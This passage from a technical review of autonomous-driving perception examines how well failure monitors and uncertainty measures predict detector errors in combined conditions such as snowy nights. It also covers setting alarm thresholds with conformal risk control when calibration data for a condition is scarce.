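| AUROC for wrong pixels | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Wrong pixels kept with 95% of correct ones | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| AUROC for unknown objects | 96.9 | 98.8 |

Mask2Former labels pixels slightly better and is better at finding unknown objects, but its confidence is much worse at predicting its own mistakes. Choosing a monitor by how well it finds unknown objects would therefore have led to the wrong choice for predicting errors. Across all submissions, the combined scores for unknown objects and for ordinary segmentation were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

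BRAVO ranks models by a harmonic mean of these scores, which penalises a model that is weak in either. Because ACDC keeps its conditions apart and FD-Shifts applies one corruption at a time, neither benchmark tests a combination such as snow at night. A tester could apply BRAVO's pixel measures to the eight cells of MUSES, provided the hardest pixels are still scored. BRAVO excludes pixels hidden by the brightest part of a flare, but on a snowy night the equivalent pixels may contain a pedestrian.

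### What to report for each cell

Four numbers per cell are enough to identify the useless predictor. Its threshold here is between 0 and 1, so it flags every snowy night and nothing else.

| | Failure rate | Within-cell AUROC | Failures missed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful predictor, clear day | 5% | 0.85 | 20% | 86.5% |
| Useful predictor, snowy night | 60% | 0.85 | 20% | 48% |
| Useless predictor, clear day | 5% | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
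| Useless predictor, snowy night | 60% | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |

Missed failures and coverage are both measured at the frozen threshold. Neither is much use alone, since a monitor can avoid missing any failures by rejecting every image. Zimmermann and colleagues' main measure, the share of people that the detector finds in accepted images, also needs a coverage figure, because a monitor could raise it by accepting only images of one person standing in good light.

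Readers can calculate the other rates from the failure rate π, the share of failures missed m, and the coverage c. The share of accepted images that fail is πm/c, which is 0.6 × 0.2/0.48 = 25% for the useful predictor on snowy nights. The false-alarm rate is 1 − (c − πm)/(1 − π), or 10% in the same case.

Each score also needs a confidence interval, and its precision depends on the number of failures as much as the number of images. If a model fails on 30 of the 75 snowy-night images in the MUSES test split, and a predictor misses 20% of those failures, the 95% interval for that miss rate is about ±14 percentage points. For an AUROC of 0.75, a standard approximation gives an interval of about ±0.12. Both calculations assume independent images, so drawing whole drives at random, as for mAP, would usually give wider and more realistic intervals. Scores for clear days can be just as uncertain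 despite having twice as many images, because a good detector may fail on only a few of them.

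## How well failures are predicted as the shift grows

Most monitors recognise bad weather more easily as it gets worse, but bad weather can make it harder to predict which images the detector will fail on. How well a monitor does each task depends largely on the signal it uses.

### The model's own confidence

The signal that needs the least extra computation is the confidence that the perception model already produces. A detector returns many boxes, so the monitor has to combine their confidences into one number per image, for which Becker and colleagues used the top three boxes. They corrupted photographs at five strengths, with effects such as noise, blur and artificial weather, and measured how well each monitor distinguished corrupted photographs from clean ones. Using the confidence of one detector, RetinaNet, the AUROC rose from 0.53 at the mildest strength to 0.78 at the strongest.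 Using uncertainty about the position of the boxes, it rose only from 0.53 to 0.65.

Average confidence is calculated only from the boxes the detector produces, so it can rise when the detector misses an object. If darkness removes a low-confidence box around a pedestrian and leaves a high-confidence one around a parked car, the average goes up.

Segmentation models give a confidence for every pixel, but the average over an image can be misleading. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, trained two segmentation models, U3HS and P2F, on the clear daytime images in Cityscapes. They used each model's average uncertainty to separate Cityscapes images from ACDC's bad-weather images, and got an AUROC of 0.30 for U3HS and 0.45 for P2F. A score below 0.5 means that the models tended to be less uncertain in bad weather. They note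 that these uncertainties were meant for finding small unknown objects, and that averaging discards the location of the uncertain pixels.

Confidence can also be well calibrated while the detector is failing badly. Mahin and colleagues calculated the expected calibration error of their five clear-day detectors in each condition. The table shows the results for three of the detectors.

| Calibration error, % | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
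|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.2 | 24.4 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| DETR | 43.8 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 53.9 | 57.9 |

YOLO11m is slightly better calibrated at night than on clear days, although its mAP50 falls by more than half. The calibration calculation includes only the boxes the detector draws, so missed objects don't affect it. About 75% of its "person" boxes are right on clear days and 74% at night, but the share of people it finds falls from 55% to 36%. Mahin and colleagues conclude that the YOLO detectors' confidence is more reliable in bad weather. This is true of the boxes they draw, but the confidence scores don't show when the detectors miss people.

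Many low-confidence boxes can also make the calibration error look small. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 boxes have a confidence of 0.01 and 1% are right, while the other 1,000 have a confidence of 0.7 and only 60% are right. The error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, even though the boxes a car would act on are overconfident by 10 percentage points. It is better to calculate the error only for boxes above the operating threshold.

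DETR's figures are weak evidence about detectors of its type. Its mAP50 on clear days was only 28, compared with 68 for YOLO11m, so it may have been badly trained.

Segmentation can give a very different result, because the pixels of a missed pedestrian are still scored. In Sun and colleagues' tests on real roads, one segmentation model had a calibration error of 8% in rain and 49% at night.

### The confidence task in MUSES

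Brödermann and colleagues designed a test of whether a model is uncertain where people also have difficulty. They count a pixel as difficult if its class changed between their two rounds of labeling or stayed unknown.

The model gives each pixel a label and a confidence, and the tester chooses a threshold below which a pixel counts as uncertain. The score then treats pixels as follows:

- If the model is uncertain and the pixel is difficult, the pixel becomes a wild card, and a wrong label there costs nothing.
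- If the model is uncertain but the pixel is easy, the pixel counts as wrong, even if its label is right.
- If the model is confident, the pixel counts as it would in ordinary PQ.

A second confidence, for which object a pixel belongs to, works similarly. The final score is an average over 16 thresholds for each confidence, which make 256 pairs.

Suppose a model labels the pedestrian in the dark coat as road but marks those pixels as uncertain. If the annotators needed the lidar to find him, the score treats those pixels as matching any label, and he counts as found if they cover more than half of him. If the annotators could recognise him from the image alone, he counts as missed.

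| Score | All classes | Background classes | Object classes | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain about every pixel | 46.9 | 58.2 | 31.3 | 34.0 |
| Model's own confidence | 44.3 | 54.3 | 30.7 | 29.7 |
| Perfect confidence | 75.2 | 78.0 | 71.2 | 71.8 |

Using the model's own confidence gave a lower score than treating every pixel as certain. The overlap of the matched segments improved slightly, from 78.3 to 80.2, but the model matched fewer segments because it was uncertain about too many easy pixels. Using the confidence did raise the scores of a few rare classes, such as bicycles, whose score rose from 17.1 to 20.7.

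The confidence may still be useful. The average includes thresholds that no one would choose, such as those that mark most of the image as uncertain, and a single well-chosen pair might score above 46.9.

"Perfect" confidence also means identifying exactly where the annotators had difficulty, not where the model is wrong. A model can mislabel a pixel that every annotator found easy, so the task is related to failure prediction but not quite the same.

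The test images include fog, rain and snow at night, but Brödermann and colleagues report this score only for the whole test set. Difficult pixels make up 14% of the pixels in clear images, 19% in snow images and 41% in fog images, and they are about four times as common at night as by day. A model could therefore raise its score by being less certain whenever an image is dark, much as a useless predictor can get a high pooled AUROC. The evaluated model had also trained on the same mix of conditions, so its score does not measure how reliable its confidence is in unfamiliar ones.

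### Disagreement between models

When several models process the same image, a monitor can use the spread of their outputs as its alarm score. If five detectors assign confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0 to a pedestrian, the spread is large and the monitor raises an alarm. If all five assign 0, the spread is zero, as it would be on an empty road, and the monitor raises no alarm.

How often this happens depends on whether the detectors tend to miss the same pedestrians. Suppose each misses 40% of pedestrians on snowy nights. If their misses were independent, all five would miss the same pedestrian about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But they all receive the same image, so if the light from a dark coat is lost in the camera's noise, none of them can detect the pedestrian. The share of pedestrians that all five miss could then approach 40%.

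Vassilev and colleagues similarly warned that their five stop-sign detectors disagreed little when they all failed. However, an ensemble was the best at finding wrong pixels in one of the BRAVO comparisons, which is evidence for using several models. Neither result covers snow at night. Adding a model that uses radar would probably help more than adding another camera model, because snow and darkness affect radar much less.

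### Distance from the training images

A monitor can also measure how unusual an image is. A neural network first turns the image into a list of numbers called features. The monitor then measures how far these are from the nearest features of training images, or estimates how densely the training images fill the surrounding region of feature space. A Gaussian mixture model estimates this density as a sum of bell-shaped clusters. A normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the features into a single bell-shaped cluster, where the density is easy to calculate.

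Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that use features from large pretrained vision models instead of the perception model, so they work even if the perception model's supplier keeps its internals secret. They set each monitor's threshold to accept 95% of familiar images, then counted the unfamiliar images it accepted. The best monitor combined a normalising flow with features from Grounding DINO, a pretrained detector. It wrongly accepted 36% of images with light artificial fog and none with thick fog.

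Schmidt and colleagues found the same trend with a Gaussian mixture model and measured how much the fog affected segmentation. The visibility figures follow from the fog densities they used.

| Visibility in artificial fog | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for recognising fog | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| mIoU of P2F | 75.8 | 73.6 | 68.5 |
| mIoU of U3HS | 58.8 | 56.2 | 51.9 |

As the fog thickens, the monitor recognises it more easily and both models become less accurate. Schmidt and colleagues report a correlation of more than 0.9 between recognition and accuracy, but with only three fog levels, almost any two quantities that change steadily would correlate strongly.

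Across different kinds of weather, the link is weaker. On ACDC, Keser and colleagues' best monitor missed at most 8% of the images in fog and at night, 4% in snow and 35% in rain. Mahin and colleagues' detectors, also tested on ACDC, lost at most 3% of their mAP50 in fog but 19% to 35% in rain. A car with both would get an alarm for nearly every foggy image, even though fog hardly affected detection, and no alarm for a third of the rainy ones. The comparison is rough because the monitor and the detectors were trained on different images.

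A monitor may also react to a new camera rather than to the weather. Schmidt and colleagues used only Cityscapes as their familiar set, and their mixture model separated it from ACDC almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. When they added fog to Cityscapes photographs, keeping the camera and streets the same, the AUROC was 0.85. Keser and colleagues avoided much of this problem by including ACDC's clear images in the familiar set.

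### Image quality

Image-quality measures assess noise, blur, haze and similar damage, whatever the image shows. Becker and colleagues trained such a monitor on a detector's features by contrastive learning, which required no examples of detector failures. They trained it to give similar features to different photographs altered by the same sequence of effects, and different features to photographs altered by different effects. The alarm score is one minus the cosine similarity between an image's features and the average features of clean photographs.

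| AUROC for recognising corrupted photographs | Mildest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive monitor | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| BRISQUE, a standard image-quality score | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Detector confidence | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The contrastive monitor has the largest advantage when the damage is mild. Real weather is harder, as tests on the DSERT-RoLL dataset show.

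| AUROC for recognising real weather | Light snow | Heavy snow | Light rain | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No artificial weather in training | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Artificial weather in training | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The monitor could not distinguish light snow from normal weather when it was trained without artificial weather. Adding artificial weather to the training made the difference between light and heavy snow much smaller. The results also depend on the dataset. On Seeing Through Fog, another set of real driving images, the same kind of training raised the AUROC for heavy snow only from 0.69 to 0.72.

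When Becker and colleagues darkened photographs with software, the monitor detected only extreme darkening. Its AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 for the first four strengths, then jumped to 0.98 at the fifth. The monitor may do better on real nights than this test suggests, because real night images also contain more noise, and it detected even the mildest artificial white noise with an AUROC of 0.98.

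### Predictors trained on past failures

A monitor can also learn directly from images on which the detector has failed. Zimmermann and colleagues ran the YOLOv8 detector on 64,115 COCO photographs of people. They marked a photograph as unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it and safe otherwise. They used 90% of the photographs to train a monitor, Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction (KGFP), and the rest to set its threshold.

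KGFP processes an image in four steps:

1. It collects YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, which correspond to small, medium and large objects.
2. It runs DINO, a general-purpose vision model, which describes the whole image in 768 numbers.
3. It merges the detector's features, combines them with DINO's description, and reduces the result to a list of 64 numbers, e₁. A separate small network reduces DINO's description to another 64 numbers, e₂.
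4. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists, (e₁ · e₂)/(|e₁||e₂|), and raises an alarm if the result is below 0.843.

Training pushes the cosine up for safe images and down for unsafe ones. Zimmermann and colleagues chose this design partly so that meaningless features would cause an alarm by default. Two random lists of 64 numbers have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of about 1/√64 = 0.125, so a random pair would have to be almost seven standard deviations above average to avoid an alarm. But snow distorts a detector's features without making them random, so this default alarm is less reliable in bad weather than it might seem.

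The table shows the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The monitors' thresholds were meant to give false alarms on 5% of familiar images.

| People found in accepted images, % | Familiar images | Weather images |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 64.3 | 66.1 |
| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 |
| DINO features only, trained on failures | 69.1 | 65.2 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 65.1 | 68.3 |

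On familiar images, KGFP cut the share of people missed from 35.7% to 15.5%, a relative reduction of 56.6%. On images of rain, snow or fog, it cut the share from 33.9% to 28.6%, a relative reduction of only 15.6%. Zimmermann and colleagues report the weather images as one group, so these results don't show how well KGFP works in snow at night.

Without a monitor, YOLOv8 found slightly more of the people in the weather images than in the familiar images. So KGFP's benefit shrank because KGFP became worse at identifying YOLOv8's failures.

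The monitor that used only DINO's features had also learned from failures, and in bad weather it was slightly worse than no monitor. The distance-based monitor, which was not trained on failures, barely reduced misses on familiar images but reduced them by about 6% in bad weather. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that failures on familiar images are often unrelated to unfamiliarity, whereas in very unusual images failure and unfamiliarity tend to occur together.

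AUROC for predicting failures shows the same pattern. KGFP scored 0.93 on familiar images and averaged 0.80 over six unfamiliar sets, which include cartoons, tattoos and the weather images. The distance-based monitor rose from 0.54 to 0.69. KGFP was still clearly ahead, but its lead shrank from 0.39 to 0.11.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the result on familiar images. First, the test photographs contain four people on average, and a single miss makes a photograph count as unsafe, so part of KGFP's gain could come from rejecting photographs of crowds. Second, the threshold comes from photographs that YOLOv8 had seen in training, where its failures are probably not typical, so the false-alarm rate on new photographs may not be 5%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% recall for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, but the average in its table for the six unfamiliar sets is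 34.2%, compared with 29.1% without a monitor.

KGFP also has to run DINO alongside the detector, which takes time, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest checking only some frames of a video. But checking every tenth frame at 30 frames per second could delay an alarm by a third of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 5 metres.

### Recognising a shift and ranking failures within it

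A simple model shows why a monitor can get better at recognising snow without getting better at predicting failures. Suppose its alarm scores on clear days and on snowy nights each follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the two averages are Δ apart. The AUROC for telling the conditions apart is

Φ(Δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It is 0.76 when Δ equals σ, 0.92 when Δ is 2σ and 0.98 when Δ is 3σ. Heavier snow increases Δ, so recognition improves.

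Among the snowy nights alone, let δ be the average score of the failures minus that of the successes. If both groups also have standard deviation σ, the AUROC for predicting failures is Φ(δ/(σ√2)), which does not contain Δ. If the alarm score depends only on the amount of snow, and every image has the same amount, δ is zero and the AUROC is 0.5 however heavy the snow.

In a given snowfall, whether perception fails or succeeds often depends on a small detail, such as whether a pedestrian is under a street lamp. Such details hardly change a score for the quality of the whole image.

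What the monitor must do depends on the car's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to drive. If the ODD excludes snowy nights, the monitor only needs to recognise them. If the ODD includes them, an alarm that sounds throughout every snowy night is of little use, so the monitor has to detect the moments when perception is failing.

Becker and colleagues provide good evidence that recognition helps identify dangerous conditions. They compared 24 kinds of image damage at five strengths and found a rank correlation of 0.85 between how easily their monitor recognised the damage and how much accuracy a detector lost. But each of the 120 data points is an average over many photographs, so the correlation does not show whether the monitor can predict which photographs within one condition will cause errors. They say that their score is not a calibrated predictor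 of failure.

Schmidt and colleagues added artificial fog to Lost & Found, a dataset of unexpected objects lying on the road, and measured how well the two segmentation models' uncertainty picked out the obstacles. The results show how far recognition and failure can diverge. The table gives average precision for obstacle pixels.

| | No fog | 600 m | 300 m | 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for recognising fog | – | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
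| Average precision, U3HS | 55.8 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 50.1 |
| Average precision, P2F | 66.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 | 69.6 |

Most of U3HS's loss, 4.1 points, occurs in the thinnest fog, which the monitor usually fails to recognise. As the fog thickens, the monitor does much better, but U3HS gets only slightly worse and P2F improves a little. An alarm for thick fog would therefore come too late for U3HS and be unnecessary for P2F, at least for this task. Real fog may have a different effect because it also reduces the light and wets the camera.

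A test by Keser and colleagues comes closer to ranking failures within a shift. They took segmentation models trained on German streets and tested them on Indian ones, so every test image was unfamiliar. They then kept only the images that their monitor rated most familiar.

| Share of Indian images kept | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU, ResNet-50 version | 43.6 | 44.7 | 46.9 | 49.4 |

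The ranking is useful because accuracy rises at every step. But gaining 5.8 points requires rejecting three-quarters of the images, which a car on the road could not do. Part of the gain may come from the type of street, since the images that look most like Germany may show wider or emptier roads.

### Evidence from combined conditions

None of these studies reports a failure-prediction score for snowy nights alone. The MUSES confidence scores are based partly on real combined conditions, but the published figures don't separate these from other conditions. The obstacle experiment combines unknown objects with fog, but the fog is artificial and the experiment does not include darkness. Keser and colleagues tested new objects together with new surroundings. Most of their monitors recognised almost all of those images as unfamiliar, but that result does not measure how well the monitors predict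 errors.

The other conclusions about weather and darkness come from single conditions or from mixed groups. These include the low calibration error of the YOLO detectors at night, the better recognition of heavy snow and the drop in KGFP's benefit in bad weather. A monitor trained on past failures would probably do worse still on a snowy night, because the image features would be even further from those it learned from. But this is an inference, and backscatter might instead make failures more obvious, for example if the brightest snow also hides the most pedestrians.

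MUSES could provide a direct test. A tester could train a detector and a failure predictor on clear days from another dataset, then calculate the predictor's AUROC separately for clear days, clear nights, snowy days and snowy nights. With roughly 175 publicly labelled snowy-night images, a detector failure rate of 40% and an AUROC of about 0.75, the AUROC's 95% interval would be roughly ±0.08, assuming the images are independent. A drop as large as KGFP's, from 0.93 to 0.80, would probably be detectable. The predictor would have to cover cars as well as people, because the snowy-night images probably show too few pedestrians to test on people alone.

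## Setting alarm thresholds for combined conditions

If engineers set the detector's confidence threshold and the monitor's alarm threshold on clear days, both systems may miss far more on a snowy night.

### Why a clear-day threshold fails elsewhere

Suppose the confidences of correct boxes on clear days follow a bell curve with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A threshold of 0.474 keeps 80% of them. If darkness and snow lower the confidence of every box, correct or incorrect, by 0.15, AUROC doesn't change, but the same threshold keeps only 44% of the correct boxes.

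A threshold can also fail when the scores hardly change. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) tested a lidar detector that rejects boxes it is uncertain about. The threshold was chosen in clear weather to keep the average share of wrong boxes among those accepted in a frame at or below 10%, then used unchanged in rain. AUROC went from 0.844 to 0.856, so uncertainty separated wrong boxes from correct ones no worse than before, but the average share of accepted boxes that were wrong rose from 9% to 17%.

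One reason is that the detector drew more wrong boxes in rain, 42% of the total compared with 33%. If the threshold lets through the same fractions of right and wrong boxes as before, the odds that an accepted box is wrong grow in proportion. Over all accepted boxes together, 12% were wrong in clear weather, so the odds in rain should be

(0.12/0.88) × (0.42/0.58)/(0.33/0.67) = 0.20,

or 17% wrong, which is what Patel and Jung measured. The rain results come from only 24 recorded scenes, all in daylight. When they counted scenes instead of frames, they had too few to show whether the threshold broke the limit.

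### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose a threshold that keeps an average loss within a budget α. The tester needs labelled calibration images that the model did not train on. For a detector, the loss L_i(τ) can be the share of objects in image i that have no matching box with a confidence of at least τ. With n images, the rule picks the highest τ for which

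(L₁(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 is the worst-case loss on the next image the car will see, where the detector misses everything in it. The highest threshold that qualifies keeps the fewest boxes. If the next image is exchangeable with the calibration images, its expected loss is at most α.

The proof requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more lenient. Misses meet this condition because lowering the confidence threshold only adds boxes. The share of accepted boxes that are wrong can rise or fall, so Patel and Jung used a related method, Learn then Test, to limit it.

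The same rule can set a monitor's alarm threshold. The calibration images are those on which perception failed, and the loss is 1 if the monitor misses the failure and 0 if it raises an alarm. If a detector fails on 40% of the roughly 175 publicly labelled snowy-night images in MUSES, there are n = 70 calibration images. With a 20% budget for missed failures, the monitor may miss at most 13 of the 70, since (13 + 1)/71 is 19.7% and (14 + 1)/71 is 21.1%.

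The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular threshold can have a higher error rate. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 10 calibration images and a 10% error budget. In that example, about one threshold in nine would have a true error rate above 20%.

### Exchangeability and the weather

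*NL2RCtrl* (2026), a paper on designing controllers, defines observations as exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. When images are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the last, so the expected loss on the last image equals the average loss over all of them.

The guarantee lapses if a car calibrated on 250 clear-day images drives into a snowy night, because the dark image always comes last and reordering the images would change their distribution. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists changes in weather, lighting and sensors as ways this can happen in driving. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound for shifted data, which grows with the distance between the calibration and test distributions. The distributions for clear days and snowy nights barely overlap,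 so the bound exceeds 100% and is no help.

Mixing some snowy nights into the calibration set does not solve the problem. If snowy nights make up 0.8% of the images, the detector could miss every object in them and add only 0.8 percentage points to the average miss rate. Weather also persists, so a car that records one snowy-night frame will probably record thousands more in a row. Calibrating each cell separately is safer, because snowy nights then need to be exchangeable only with other snowy nights.

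### The correction for a small cell

If R is the average loss on the n calibration images, the rule becomes R ≤ α − (1 − α)/n. When α is 20%, the observed miss rate can be at most 20% − 80%/n.

| Calibration images | 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest miss rate allowed | None qualifies | 0% | 8.6% | 15.8% | 19.7% |

With three images, even a threshold that makes no errors gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 25%, so no threshold can meet an error budget of 20%. A budget of α requires at least 1/α − 1 images, which is 4 for a 20% budget, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%.

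These numbers look manageable for rare cells unless the detector misses enough objects at any threshold to use up most of the budget. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) found that their detector missed 11–18% of the objects even when they kept boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001. If it misses 18%, a 20% budget leaves only 2% for the 80%/n term, so n, the number of calibration images, must be at least 40.

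Frames from the same drive are also not independent, so a tester should average the loss over each recording and let n be the number of recordings. K-Radar may have only three sequences of rain at night, which would be too few for a 20% budget even though they contain 1,793 frames. With the same budget, its six sequences of sleet at night would allow a miss rate of at most 6.7%.

Patel and Jung wanted a stronger guarantee, 95% confidence that the limit holds for the threshold actually chosen. For a limit of α, that takes at least ln 0.05/ln(1 − α) independent recordings, even if none of them contains an error. A 20% limit therefore needs at least 14 recordings, and a 1% limit needs at least 299, about twice the 150 scenes in the nuScenes validation set.

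### The cost of a miss budget at night

Taylor and colleagues applied the rule to YOLOv8x, a detector trained on COCO, without retraining it. They took the method from the first step of *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) and calibrated it separately for each condition, with a 20% budget.

| Images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
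| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | Not given |
| DAWN, each kind of weather | One per condition | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | From clear days | 28–36% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | One per condition | Within budget | 43–117 |

Taylor and colleagues divided the BDD100K images into seven bins by weather and time of day, but gave only these ranges for the night bins. The bins appear to be clear, rainy and snowy nights, and clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy days. These categories contain 8,092 validation images according to the counts in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026), and the seven bins contain 8,090.

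If so, a clear-day threshold misses between 28% and 36% of objects on snowy nights, and the miss rate on clear nights is within 8 percentage points of the snowy-night rate. The ranges don't show which rate is higher. Darkness may therefore cause most of the loss, with snow adding little or even helping.

There are so many false alarms partly because the budget is close to the limit of what the detector can find. Finding the last few objects requires a threshold so low that the detector also keeps a great many spurious boxes. Many of the objects are tiny. In Becker and colleagues' city-night images, 70% of the vehicles are less than 32 pixels high after scaling to a width of 640 pixels. Some of the "false" alarms may also be real objects that annotators could not see in the dark. A car can't brake for 117 boxes per image, although tracking software could discard those that don't persist from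 frame to frame. A looser budget, or one that leaves out distant vehicles, would probably produce far fewer false alarms.

A detector could also miss most of the people in the same city-night images and stay within the 20% budget, because those images contain about nine vehicles for every person and the loss counts every object in an image equally. A tester can set a separate budget for people and use the lower of the two confidence thresholds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the most cautious of several such thresholds satisfies all the budgets.

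The DAWN results come from random halves of the same bin, one for calibration and the other for testing. The random split makes the halves close to exchangeable, so the results confirm that the method works as the theory predicts. They are weaker evidence that it will work in next winter's snow or with a different camera.

### Putting a price on a miss

A fixed miss budget does not limit the number of false alarms. Taylor and colleagues instead propose fixing the trade-off with a setting, λ, which is the number of false alarms the user would accept to avoid one miss.

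Suppose a box has probability p of being a real object. Keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The car should therefore keep the box if 1 − p ≤ λp, or

p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

At λ = 1 the box needs a probability of at least 50%, and at λ = 10 only 9.1%.

A second model estimates p from the detector's outputs, such as the box's confidence, its size and its overlap with stronger boxes. Taylor and colleagues trained it on 21,831 BDD100K images. Its probabilities are well calibrated on other BDD100K images, but in DAWN's fog images, about 17% of the boxes with estimates near the 9.1% cut were real. At λ = 10, the rule would therefore drop some boxes worth keeping.

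The car can use this rule without identifying the weather. Once λ is fixed, separate thresholds for each kind of weather give a total cost between 0.98 and 1.03 times that of a single threshold, so they hardly help. Becker and colleagues found something similar with a smaller detector, where setting the threshold separately for each condition in BDD100K raised the F1 score for vehicles by at most 0.014. Thresholds need to change with the weather mainly when the aim is to hold the miss rate constant.

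However, λ does not limit the miss rate, which could be 20% on a clear day and 35% on a snowy night at the same setting. Taylor and colleagues plan to use conformal risk control to find, for each condition, the smallest λ that keeps the miss rate within the allowed limit. The car would then use that value or the user's, whichever is larger. This would restore the guarantee, but the car would again have to identify the condition it was in. They also plan to run the full comparison on BDD100K and DAWN and to correct the probabilities for each condition.

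### When a cell has too little data

A threshold for snowy nights is useful only if the car can detect a snowy night. A clock or light sensor can indicate darkness, but weather is harder to detect, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-only estimators did not isolate fog. Patel and Jung point out that errors in detecting these conditions must also fit within the budget.

Suppose a detector misses 20% of objects on snowy nights with the correct threshold and 32% with the clear-day threshold. If the car mistakes one snowy-night image in ten for a clear day, the average miss rate is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 32% = 21.2%. To bring the average back to 20%, the miss rate with the snowy-night threshold has to fall to 18.7%. If the detector cannot find 18% of the objects at any threshold, this lower target raises the minimum number of calibration images from 40 to 122.

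A tester who lacks the images has four main options, which differ in what the car must recognise.

| Option | What the car must recognise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pool similar cells | The pool, such as "night" | The budget holds for the pool, not for each cell |
| Use the worst measured cell | Nothing, if the threshold applies everywhere | Many false alarms, and the new cell may be worse still |
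| Weight the calibration data | How much each image resembles the new condition | Needs some labelled images like those in the cell |
| Exclude the cell from the ODD | The cell itself, as it begins | The car has to stop or hand over control |

Ding and colleagues pool classes whose scores have similar distributions and calibrate each group together. The guarantee then applies to the group as a whole, and how far one class can fall short of it depends on how similar the classes are, as *pintervals* (2026), a paper on statistical software, also notes. Pooling all nights is attractive because the car only has to recognise darkness, but it can hide a high miss rate on snowy nights. These make up only 7% of BDD100K's night images taken in clear, rainy or snowy weather. If the detector missed 18% of objects on clear and rainy nights, it could miss 46% on snowy nights and the pool would still meet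 a 20% limit.

To help choose which conditions to pool, Becker and colleagues' measurements compare how a detector's recall, precision and false alarms change with the threshold in each condition. For vehicles, the distance from a clear day is 0.42 for a snowy day, which is within the noise, 1.88 for a clear night and 1.77 for a snowy night. If these distances obey the triangle inequality, a snowy night is at least 1.35 from a snowy day, so those two should not share a threshold. A snowy night may be close to a clear night, but their similar distances from a clear day don't prove it.

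*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) offers a method for overlapping groups such as "night" and "snow", but separate guarantees for night and snow do not cover snowy nights. BDD100K's validation set has 422 images of snowy days and 273 of snowy nights, so a detector that missed 12% by day and 32% at night would meet a 20% limit on misses in snow.

The car could always use the lowest confidence threshold required by any measured set of conditions. It would then need no weather signal, but would produce many false alarms on clear days. As a compromise, it could use this threshold unless it is confident that it is in conditions that have their own threshold. Neither approach guarantees anything about sets of conditions that nobody has measured. On Diverse-Weather, the detectors scored lower on rainy nights than on clear nights or in rain at dusk, so the worst single condition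 is not a safe substitute for a combination.

**Weighting.** Angelopoulos and colleagues also show how to give more weight to calibration images that resemble the current one. If image i has weight w_i and the current image has weight w, the rule becomes

(Σ w_i L_i(τ) + w)/(Σ w_i + w) ≤ α.

If 5 of 250 calibration images resemble a snowy night and have the same weight as the current image, while the rest have zero weight, the rule behaves as if n were 5 and allows a miss rate of only 4%. If no calibration image resembles a snowy night, the left side is 1 and no threshold qualifies, so weighting cannot make up for a cell with no calibration images.

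A classifier can estimate the weights from unlabelled footage of the new condition, which is cheaper than labelling it, but the classifier has to recognise the weather from the image. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) lets the user choose the weights instead. Taylor and colleagues report that this reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6% on artificial data with sudden changes, where the target was 20%. The method's bound includes a distance that nobody knows in practice.

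To avoid naming the condition, Becker and colleagues use a monitor that predicts, from a single image, how the detector's recall and false alarms will vary with the threshold. On artificially degraded photographs, the average error of the predicted curves was 0.077 for pairs of effects that appeared together in training and 0.081 for pairs that did not. Using one average curve for every image gave an error of about 0.2.

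That is encouraging for combined conditions, but the predictions can be wrong. When Becker and colleagues used them without further calibration to try to keep false alarms below 0.1 per image, the monitor exceeded that limit in about 10 of 18 conditions. On real city nights, its predictions for people were worse than the average curve.

The maker can exclude the cell from the ODD, which the ISO 34503 format allows. Patel and Jung list restricting the ODD as one response when a test shows that a threshold violates its limit. If there is too little data to decide, they recommend treating the condition as unverified and collecting more.

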